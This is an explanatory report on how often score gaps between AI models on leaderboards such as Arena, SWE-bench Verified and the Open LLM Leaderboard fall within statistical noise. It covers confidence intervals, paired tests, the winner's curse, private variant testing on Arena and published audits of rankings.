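# How often leaderboard differences between AI models fall within statistical noise

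## How to tell whether a gap between two models exceeds noise

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by score. Some leaderboards, such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), calculate the score from people's votes between pairs of answers. Others use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule that marks each attempt right or wrong. Companies quote the same scores when they release a model. The scores of adjacent models often differ by one percentage point (pp) or less, and a gap that small may come from a real difference between the models or from luck.

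A benchmark score is the share of tasks the model solved. Most readers take it as an estimate of the share the model would solve across all tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made that reading explicit by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Formulas for error bars, comparisons and sample sizes then follow from ordinary statistics. Much current practice goes back to that article. Miller also noted that the industry habitually printed the highest number in bold, often without testing it for significance.

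### Why a score moves

Sampling noise comes from which tasks happened to go into the benchmark. A different set of 500 programming tasks of the same kind would have raised some models' scores a little and lowered others.

Run-to-run variation is the difference in a model's results when it repeats the same tasks under the same conditions. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

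A set-up effect is a shift in the score caused by how someone ran the test. It can come from the prompt, the hardware, the API provider (the company that serves the model) or the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and prompts and runs it as an agent). Averaging over many runs with the same set-up reduces run-to-run variation but does not reduce the set-up effect, because every run contains the same shift. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, classifies prompt formatting as run-to-run noise because a tester could vary the prompt and measure the result. That works in principle, but a score from a single prompt still includes that prompt's effect.

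Statistics cannot repair this kind of error afterwards. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for comparing models and acknowledges that the library cannot correct for scores produced under inconsistent protocols. Statistics also cannot fix mistakes in the answer key. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman et al., 2026) points out that a model loses a point for answering a mislabelled question correctly, and that two models a fraction of a point apart can swap places for that reason alone. The formulas below assume that both models ran under the same conditions and that the answer key is right.

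### From one score to a gap

Suppose two models each attempt the same 500 tasks once. Model A solves 396 of them (79.2%) and model B solves 392 (78.4%), so A leads by 0.8 percentage points.

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). A's standard error is √(0.792 × 0.208/500), or 1.8 pp, and B's is almost the same. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, and 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true score. The margin is about ±3.6 pp for each model, so A's interval runs from 75.6% to 82.8% and B's from 74.8% to 82.0%.

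With one attempt per task, this standard error covers both sampling noise and run-to-run variation. Some benchmarks instead publish the spread of scores over several runs on the same tasks. Wang objects that these error bars leave out sampling noise, which can make them misleadingly small.

The gap is more uncertain than either score, because both scores can be off. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the error of the gap is √(1.82² + 1.84²), or about 2.6 pp, and its 95% interval is ±5.1 pp. A lead of 0.8 pp is well within that margin.

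But the errors are not independent here, because both models faced the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the tasks on which the models differ, since the rest don't help distinguish them. Suppose both models solve 369 tasks and both fail 81. Of the remaining 50, only A solved 27 and only B solved 23. The standard error of the gap is now roughly √50/500, or 1.4 pp, and the interval narrows to ±2.8 pp. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 0.57, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Similarly, 50 tosses of a fair coin come out at least as uneven as 27 to 23 about two times in three. (McNemar's test, one of those in Chandrahas's library, formalizes this coin comparison.) A's lead is therefore unresolved with or without pairing, though pairing cut the margin of error almost in half. With 50 disagreements,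 the split would have to reach about 32 to 18, a gap of 2.8 pp, to clear the threshold.

Pairing requires task-by-task results for both models, and a release table usually gives only totals. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap is about equal to the standard error of one model's score, which can be estimated from the totals. In the example this would give ±3.6 pp, which corresponds to disagreement on about 80 tasks rather than 50. The paired standard error will be smaller than this estimate for models that resemble each other more closely.

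The difference between two models can be significant even when their published intervals overlap, so the common habit of calling any overlap a tie is too strict. Two intervals of ±3.6 pp overlap until the gap reaches 7.2 pp, but a gap of 5.1 pp is already significant if the errors are independent, and 2.8 pp is enough in the paired comparison above. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that two models are equal. In the example, the paired interval runs from B leading by 2.0 pp to A leading by 3.6 pp, and a true gap anywhere in that range is consistent with the data.

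### How many questions a one-point gap needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning. In its simplest form, with one answer per question, the number of questions required is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree and δ is the true gap to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (statisticians call this 80% power). For a 1 pp gap between models that disagree on 10% of questions, n comes to about 7,840. Without pairing, and at accuracies near 79%, it would be about 26,000. Run the other way, the formula shows that a 500-task benchmark can reliably detect gaps of only about 4 pp between such models. Because δ enters as a square, halving the gap quadruples the questions.

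Repeated runs can substitute for some of those questions. Miller considers a case where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can cut it by at most two thirds, because repetition doesn't remove the noise from the choice of questions. The gain can be larger in a paired comparison of two models, because pairing already removes much of that noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang puts the smallest significant gap at 11 pp for an unpaired test of single answers, 8 pp for a paired one, and 2 to 4 pp for a paired test that averages many answers per question from both models.

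### Small benchmarks and related questions

The interval formula relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees a bell-shaped error only when there are enough questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores and counted how often the intervals contained the true score. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. In the extreme case, when a model solves all 20 of 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's ability were known for certain. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with simple Bayesian intervals, runs from about 84% to 100% for the same result. They decline to name a cut-off above which the ordinary formula becomes safe. For model A's 396 of 500, the Wilson interval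 is 75.4% to 82.5%, almost the same as the ordinary one.

Related questions also make a score less certain, even on a large benchmark. If ten questions concern one passage, a model that misreads it may miss all ten, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions. Miller recommends computing the standard error over groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, this made the standard error about three times as large. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows the same effect using school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 pp from draw to draw when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 pp when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, the interval computed without grouping was as narrow as with 100, and it contained the true score about half the time.

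The effect of grouping depends on how alike the questions in each group are. SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted benchmark, takes its 500 programming tasks from only 12 code repositories. But Qiu found that for a typical entry, differences between repositories account for only about 3% of the variation in outcomes.

### Many models and the winner's curse

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison, but a leaderboard contains many. Four models make six pairs, and ten models make 45. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, calculates that with four equally good models, the chance of at least one spurious "significant" gap would be 26% if the six tests were independent. In a simulation with shared questions, it was 19%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For ten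 models, this raises the threshold on z from 1.96 to about 3.3, and the gap required in the 500-task example from 2.8 to about 4.6 pp. Mandujano Reyes also tested six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after it. A reader who picked one pair in advance, such as two models they are considering buying, doesn't need the stricter threshold.

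The top score on a leaderboard also overstates the model's true level on average, because the model in first place probably got there partly by luck. This is called the winner's curse. Among equally good models measured independently, the best of 10 scores about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, the best of 27 about 2.0, and the best of 50 about 2.25. These figures are half the expected distance between the highest and lowest of that many random draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates that distance and gives a formula for other sample sizes. If the standard error is 1.8 pp, the best of 10 would score about 2.8 pp too high on average. The same arithmetic applies when one developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result.

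The inflation is smaller than this when models share a benchmark, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores together. If every pair among those ten models disagreed on 10% of the 500 tasks, it would be about 1.5 pp. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the inflation on real leaderboards by redrawing the tasks thousands of times, re-ranking the models each time, and measuring how far each winner's new score exceeded its original one. For the two entries tied at the top of SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, the estimate was 0.9 pp, slightly more than A's whole lead over B in the example.

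They also checked the effect without relying on the redraws, by ranking the models on a random half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescoring the winner on the other half. The winner's first score was too high by 2.4 pp on average, and their correction reduced the error to 0.7 pp. Using half the tasks makes the overstatement about 1.4 times as large as it would be on the full benchmark. Keeping the questions secret does not help, since the bias comes from sampling noise. Adding tasks does, but halving the overstatement takes about four times as many.

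### Whether a fixed test has sampling noise at all

One reasonable objection to counting the choice of tasks as a source of error is that every model takes the same 500 tasks, which nobody drew at random. If the claim is only that A did better than B on those tasks, their selection adds no error. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat the question set as the entire population of interest. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) accepts this view for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. A repeat of the test would use the same problems, so their differing difficulty is not noise. When the problems stand in for a wider population of tasks, however, the same paper holds that the error estimate must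 also include the variation from sampling the problems.

The right error bars for a fixed set of problems can be very different from those for the wider population of problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined a coding test of 99 problems with five runs each. Treating all 495 runs as independent results, a common shortcut, gave an interval that was about half the correct width for the wider population and about twice the correct width for the fixed 99 problems.

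Wang replies that people rarely want the narrow claim. It suits a driving-theory test with published questions, or a list of famous open problems where the goal is to solve those particular problems. But people consult a coding leaderboard to guess how a model will do on their own code, which is not among the 500 tasks. Sampling noise matters for that guess. If anything, the interval is too narrow, because it covers new tasks similar to the benchmark's, and a reader's own work may resemble those only loosely.

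Even if we only care about these 500 tasks, A's lead could be due to chance. Wang found that in paired comparisons, variation between runs is typically larger than the noise from sampling tasks. If that holds for A and B, at least half the variance of their gap comes from randomness in the models' answers. With one run each, the interval for the gap on these 500 tasks would then still be about ±2 percentage points or wider, so another run could easily put B ahead.

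## Ratings from human votes: intervals, ties and private testing on Arena

Arena has no fixed set of questions. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Each vote involves a new prompt and two new answers, so Arena's error bars cover both sampling noise and run-to-run variation. Because future visitors will ask different questions, the issue of whether a fixed test has sampling noise doesn't apply to Arena.

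### From votes to a score

Arena ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking players by their match results, because a plain win rate would overrate a model that met weak opponents. The method gives each AI model a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often the first model should beat the second. The fit chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). Two models can be compared even if they never met, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the scores imply that A would usually beat C.

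Arena then puts the numbers on a scale like that of chess ratings. On this scale, a model that leads another by g points should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

A 4-point lead corresponds to winning 50.6% of the time, an 11-point lead to 51.6%, and an 87-point lead to 62%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every score would not change these win rates.

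Arena simplifies by giving each model a single score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this simplification on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores implied. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details where they differ. Correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard. But the scores probably understate how often the better of two versions wins, which is what a developer cares about when updating a model.

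The noise in a score depends mainly on the number of votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate that n votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of about 347/√n points. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points and the 95% margin of error is about ±12 points.

### The text leaderboard in November 2026

Arena's full text table from mid-November 2026 has 421 models. These are some of its rows:

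| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |
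| 100 | a DeepSeek model | 1439 ± 4 | 51,180 | 87–117 |

Only one of the 420 adjacent pairs in the table has intervals that don't overlap, by this report's own count from Arena's rounded figures. That pair is near the bottom, at ranks 416 and 417, with scores of 1024 ± 11 and 996 ± 12. The rounded intervals for ranks 2 and 3 touch only at 1517.

This happens because the models' scores are so close together. The table spans 573 points, and adjacent models are 1.4 points apart on average (0.9 in the top 100). By the formula above, a 1-point gap would be statistically significant only if each model had about 930,000 votes, and no model in the table has more than 195,000.

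### What the rank spread means

Arena shows this uncertainty as a rank spread, which runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its interval. In effect, these are the ranks the model would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom, or the reverse. Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

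This rule is cautious. Ranks 2 and 3 count as tied, but their gap is 11 points, with a standard error of about 4.0 if the two errors are independent. That gives z = 2.8, above the usual threshold of 1.96. About six of the 420 adjacent pairs differ significantly by this simpler test, and five of those are below rank 400.

The rule can even produce a tie between models whose intervals don't overlap. The lower end of Gemini 4 Argon's interval is 1517, and the upper end of Claude Opus 5.5's is 1513. The 15-point gap between the models has a z of 3.8. But Argon could rank as low as third and Opus 5.5 as high as third, so Arena's definition makes them tied because their rank spreads overlap, even though they could not both be third at once.

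The choice of rule therefore changes how many models are tied with the leader. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader, is tied with ranks 2 to 8 by rank spread, with ranks 2 and 3 by overlapping intervals, and with only rank 2 by the z test. Muse Spark 1.3, at rank 10, has a rank spread of 18 places, from 4 to 21, but is tied with roughly ranks 7 to 15 by separate z tests.

A z above 1.96 does not always indicate a reliable difference. The gap between ranks 2 and 3 has a z of 2.8, but comparing all pairs among ten models requires about 3.3. The gap also shrank within days. In the table that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Argon had 1,520 points and Muse Wonder 1,512, and a new entry, Gemini 4 Neon, had taken third place. If the margins of error were unchanged, z for the 8-point gap would be about 2.0.

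The order is clear for models further apart in the ranking. Rank 1 leads rank 10 by 29 points (z = 5.1) and rank 100 by 87 points (z = 16). Even so, voters would prefer the 100th-ranked model to the top one about 38% of the time.

Arena also now gives every model a unique rank, which makes close results look more decisive than they once did. Readers have to check the rank spread to find ties. Under the older rule, which Singh and colleagues record, a model's rank was one plus the number of models clearly above it, so the top three in November would all have ranked first.

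### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranked first. They estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to confirm that the order had changed. In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two was enough to move one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

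In both votes, the second-placed version lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote affects a score roughly in proportion to how surprising the result was. A model expected to win 95% of the time falls 0.95 of a win short of expectation when it loses, compared with 0.5 in an even match.

This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the two votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Deleting two at random would rarely change the leader. The result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were almost level, which is further evidence of a tie at the top. It does not show that the other 57,475 votes were worthless. The same method changed the leader among NBA teams by deleting 17 of 109,892 games.

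Other datasets were less sensitive to deleted votes. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, displacing the leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). Intervals offer only partial protection. In some of the arenas that Huang and colleagues tested, a model that was alone in first place under Arena's interval-based ranking lost that position after they deleted a small fraction of the votes.

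### Private testing and the best of many variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues examined how this affects the scores. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Their data covered 2 million battles (single comparisons between two models) and 243 models from 42 developers. To find the hidden models, they collected another 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Models don't always identify themselves correctly, so these counts are approximate.

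A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from the winner's curse. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200, and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher than a single submission would. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which is hard to square with the main result.)

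The organization behind Arena, then called LMArena, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary variance, and estimated the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The disagreement is mostly about how much the variants differ. Suppose first that 50 variants are identical and each gets 3,000 votes. The standard error is 6.3 points, and the highest of the 50 scores is too high by about 2.25 standard errors on average, or 14 points. LMArena's figure is close to that. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for the same case, using an approximation that is somewhat too high for 50 variants. For 27 identical variants, the boost would be about 13 points, which is the gap between rank 4 and rank 12 in the November table.

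If the variants differ in quality with a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues estimate that choosing the best of 50 adds about 56 points, while the more exact calculation gives 47. Their main simulation result, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, implies a standard deviation of about 27. They had to assume how much the variants differed because they had no access to the private variants' scores.

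Most of this larger boost, however, reflects a real difference between the variants. In the 47-point case, the winning variant is about 43 points better than the average variant, and luck adds only about 4 points. LMArena is therefore right that a large boost has to come from a better model, or at least one that Arena's voters prefer. It considers helping developers find that model part of a benchmark's job.

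The comparison may still be unfair, because a developer that submits one model can't pick the voters' favourite from 50 candidates. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only its developer could test several variants. Singh and colleagues also found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena answered that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed.

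LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. The part due to luck fades gradually. If Arena keeps the original 3,000 votes in the total, a 14-point overstatement falls to about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to 1.4 points after 27,000. The part due to choosing a better variant stays. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. By this arithmetic, more than half of the overstatement due to luck could remain when the label was removed.

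### Two scores for the same model

Singh and colleagues also tested the real leaderboard in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points either side. Four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary noise. It gave slightly different scores, 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of 18 to 22 points, and pointed out that the intervals overlapped. The paper's figures support this, since the 17-point gap has a z-score of about 1.1, and two identical models would differ by at least that much about one time in four. Still, the experiment shows that a difference of four places can mean little when the margins are this wide.

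The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The difference has a z of about 2.2, so it is probably real. A developer free to publish only the higher score would have gained 38 points over publishing the lower one, though some of that gain would have been luck.

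### Unequal sampling and removed models

Arena shows some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller developer, exceeded 3.3%. A model with ten times the votes has a margin of error about a third as wide. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors. Unequal sampling on its own makes some scores less precise but does not bias them, and the published intervals reflect the lower precision.

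Removing models can cause a different kind of error. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models appeared in almost no battles, though Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Their scores stayed on the leaderboard but were based mostly on prompts from when they were active. The share of prompts not in English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at other languages but left before the change may have a score that is too low.

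Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task, shifting the mix from one kind to the other halfway through 2,000 battles. Removing one model at the halfway point produced a completely different final ranking from keeping it in. In a second simulation, with seven models of known strength, the ranking was correct when every pair could be compared. When they restricted which pairs could be compared, the bottom four models came out in the wrong order.

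These simulations show how removing models can distort a ranking, but they don't measure how much it has distorted Arena's. The simulated models differed sharply between tasks, with one beating another 90% of the time on the first kind of task and 20% on the second. Real models may be more consistent. If the distortion occurs, it behaves like a set-up effect, and Arena's intervals don't include it. In its reply, LMArena promised clearer information about how it retires models and explicit labels on retired ones.

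### What Arena has changed

Arena has since made several changes that bear on these criticisms. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that models with fewer votes would have a fairer influence on the scores. This widened the intervals and produced more ties. Arena also replaced its method of calculating intervals, which resampled the votes many times, with a formula that gave nearly the same results.

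In September 2025 Arena started removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. That month it also started adding a "preliminary" label, as promised, to models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the changelog entry doesn't give a number. The changelog has no entry about publishing the score of every variant tested, the remedy that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent.

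Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-to-one chats that it converts into battles partway through. The many extra votes narrow the intervals, but they brought two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and corrects for them in the scores. The new votes also come from longer conversations with more coding and harder prompts, so a model's score can move by a few points even if the model hasn't changed.

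## Benchmark rankings, record claims and release tables

On a benchmark, unlike on Arena, every model answers the same questions, so anyone with the question-by-question results can run a paired comparison. Researchers have checked several leaderboards to see how many neighbouring models differ by more than statistical noise. The share ranges from almost none to about five in eight.

### Counting the gaps between neighbours

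The largest audit covers the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models in 2023 and 2024. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) used the results of 395 models on 28,659 questions to test 394 claims that one model was better than the next model in the ranking. The evidence was too weak to support 391 of these claims. The median z-score was 0.17, and only one claim in 20 had a z-score above 0.78.

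The significance threshold was also lenient. The test was one-sided, checking only whether the higher-ranked model was better, which lowers the required z-score from 1.96 to 1.645. The three claims that passed belonged to the top three models, with z-scores of 2.61, 3.26 and 1.81, so the third would fail the usual two-sided test.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, shows a similar pattern. Each of its 26 entries attempted every task at least five times. When the tasks are treated as a sample, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring entries are within noise, and the entries ranked 5 to 13 all score between 62% and 67%. But across all 325 pairs of entries, only 23% of the differences are within noise.

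Two other audits resolved more of the gaps between neighbouring models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the ten best models on MMLU-Pro and found four of nine neighbouring pairs unresolved. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, the older and easier version of that benchmark, and found that three of eight gaps were not significant.

| Leaderboard | Entries | Questions | Unresolved neighbours | What counts as resolved |
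|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 395 | 28,659 | 391 of 394 | z above 1.645, paired |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 26 | 89 | 24 of 25 | outside the noise when whole tasks are redrawn |
| MMLU-Pro, top ten | 10 | 12,032 | 4 of 9 | z above about 2.8, paired |
| MMLU, nine models | 9 | 14,042 | 3 of 8 | significant after correction for 36 pairs, unpaired |

### Why the counts differ

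Most of the variation between leaderboards comes from how close together their models score and how many questions they use. The nine MMLU models range from 69.4% to 89.9%, so neighbours are 2.6 percentage points (pp) apart on average. With 14,042 questions, a single unpaired test can resolve gaps of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 pp. On Terminal-Bench, neighbours in ranks 5 to 13 are 0.6 pp apart on average. A score of 65% on its 89 tasks has a standard error of about 5 pp with one attempt per task and just over 4 pp with five. If twice as many models fill the same score range, the average gap halves, and resolving it takes about four times as many questions.

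The total number of questions can be misleading, however. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of six benchmark scores, so GSM8K's 1,319 school mathematics problems counted as much as MMLU's 14,042 questions. Most of the noise in the average therefore came from the smaller benchmarks. Yang and Chen trained a family of closely related models and scored them on just these two benchmarks. GSM8K had 8.6% of the questions but accounted for about 91% of the variance in the average score.

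Kotawala also compared five small open models on four benchmarks, testing all 40 pairs rather than only neighbours in the ranking. All seven pairs within 2 percentage points of each other were unresolved, as were four of the ten pairs between 2 and 5 points apart. The 23 pairs further apart were all resolved.

Whether a lead is resolved depends on more than its size. In the MMLU-Pro audit, the seventh model's 0.91 pp lead over the eighth was resolved, but the eighth's 0.86 pp lead over the ninth was not. The seventh and eighth models disagreed on fewer questions, which made a small gap easier to distinguish from noise. The fourth model's 6.6 pp lead over the fifth came largely from particular subjects. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as groups of related questions, that lead became unresolved, and the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six.

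The audits also use different thresholds. Kotawala's threshold is a z of about 2.8, because it includes the 80% power requirement explained earlier. One of the four unresolved pairs has a z of about 2.7, so the ordinary test would leave only three unresolved. Chandrahas corrects for all 36 possible pairs of models. Without that correction, all eight gaps would be significant, since the three that failed have z values between 2.2 and 2.4.

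According to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), a claim about an overall winner needs a correction for multiple comparisons and a statement of which comparisons it covers. A buyer who had already narrowed the choice to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wouldn't have needed the correction, and could have relied on the 0.8-percentage-point difference between their MMLU scores if both came from the same test conditions.

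The stricter rule that two models' intervals must not overlap leaves most neighbours in a ranking unresolved. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) applied it to the rankings of 39 models in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. The rule separated seven of 38 neighbouring pairs on summarization, two on question answering and one on topic extraction. The best summarizer was still clearly ahead of every other model, but 16 models shared the top group on question answering.

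At the other extreme, Khosravi and Huo (2026) used results from the same 395 models as Yang and Chen in *Rank Confidence Sequences* and confirmed between 95.5% and 99.6% of pairwise orderings, depending on the benchmark. They took the narrow view described earlier, in which only the fixed set of questions matters. Under that view, the order is known exactly once every model has answered all the questions, so these percentages can't be compared with the other figures.

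The halfway results are more informative, because half of the questions still had to be predicted from the other half. At that point the method had confirmed 86% of the orderings on MMLU and 26% on WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test, but none among the 20 best models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The method is cautious because it lets people check the standings as often as they like without raising the error rate.

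### How many hidden variants a lead could survive

Even a lead that passes the test may partly result from selection, if the developer privately tried many variants and submitted the best, as Meta did with 27 on Arena. Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being evidence that the developer has a better model than its rival.

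How much trying more variants raises the chance of a lucky score depends on how alike the variants are. Trying 27 identical copies gives no more chances than trying one, while variants that differ a lot each add another chance. The Bonferroni correction is valid for any degree of similarity, and for 27 variants it raises the one-sided threshold from 1.645 to about 2.9. On the first Open LLM Leaderboard, the second-placed model's lead (z = 3.26) exceeds that threshold, but the leader's (z = 2.61) doesn't. The third-placed model's lead falls short of the corrected threshold with as few as three variants.

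Assuming that the variants resemble each other helps the leader's claim less than one might expect. If their scores correlate at 0.56 or more, about the lowest value in the 12 public model families that Yang and Chen examined, the leader's margin survives their fullest adjustment for eight hidden variants. Surviving the adjustment for 27 requires a correlation of at least 0.85. None of the families they measured on the leaderboard's kind of average score reached that level for every pair of models. They have no evidence that anyone tested hidden variants on this leaderboard, so the leader's claim is unproven rather than refuted.

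### How much of the winning score is luck

The estimate quoted earlier, that luck adds 0.9 pp to the top score on SWE-bench Verified, comes from a snapshot of February 2026 with 173 entries and 500 tasks. Xu and colleagues used a form of bootstrap, a method that treats the observed data as a stand-in for the wider population. In detail, it works like this:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep all 173 entries' results on each.
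2. Rank the entries on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the new winner and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a score on 500 tasks is less noisy than one on 268.

The correction for first place is 1.12 percentage points. Because two entries tie at the top, Xu and colleagues average the corrections for first and second place. The average is 0.90 points, which lowers both leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

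Drawing 268 tasks rather than 500 matters when models are nearly tied, because a full-size redraw overstates how reliable the small gaps in the published ranking are, while a smaller one allows noise to change the order of close models. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, the winner's score was 1.41 pp too high on average. Correcting it with the smaller redraws cut this error to 0.21 pp, compared with 0.46 pp for full-size redraws. On the real leaderboard, drawing even fewer tasks would raise the estimated inflation of the top score to as much as 1.9 pp, so the published estimate is at the low end.

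In the split-half check described earlier, the correction cut the average overstatement on SWE-bench Verified from 1.96 to 0.18 pp. It worked less well on very small benchmarks. On a 50-task test of instruction following, it left 3.2 pp of a 7.8 pp overstatement, and on another 50-task test it overcorrected by 1.6 pp.

In the same redraws, the two SWE-bench Verified leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry, which scored 78.8%, came first 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues then found the range of ranks that each entry held in at least 80% of the redraws, and grouped entries whose ranges had a rank in common, which put thirteen entries in the top tier.

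The size of the top tier depends heavily on the 80% level. The tier has 15 entries at 90%, 24 at 95%, and 29 at 99%. Its size also depends on whether tasks from the same code repository count as related. A version that moves all of a repository's tasks together leaves only four entries in the top tier, but Xu and colleagues treat it as a stress test because there are only 12 repositories.

The method put several models in the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks tested. The two with a single leader were the telecom section of Tau2-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, and a pooled set of 318 LiveBench tasks covering coding, language and instruction following. At 90%, the top telecom tier has two models. The top LiveBench tier still has one model at 95% but has six at 99%. On the airline section of Tau2-Bench, which has only 50 tasks, all seven models fall into one tier at 90%.

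When many models score this close together, the top-ranked model may well not be the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured this with benchmark data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was actually the best model between 0% and 58% of the time. Sets large enough to include the best model 95% of the time contained 8 to 35 models.

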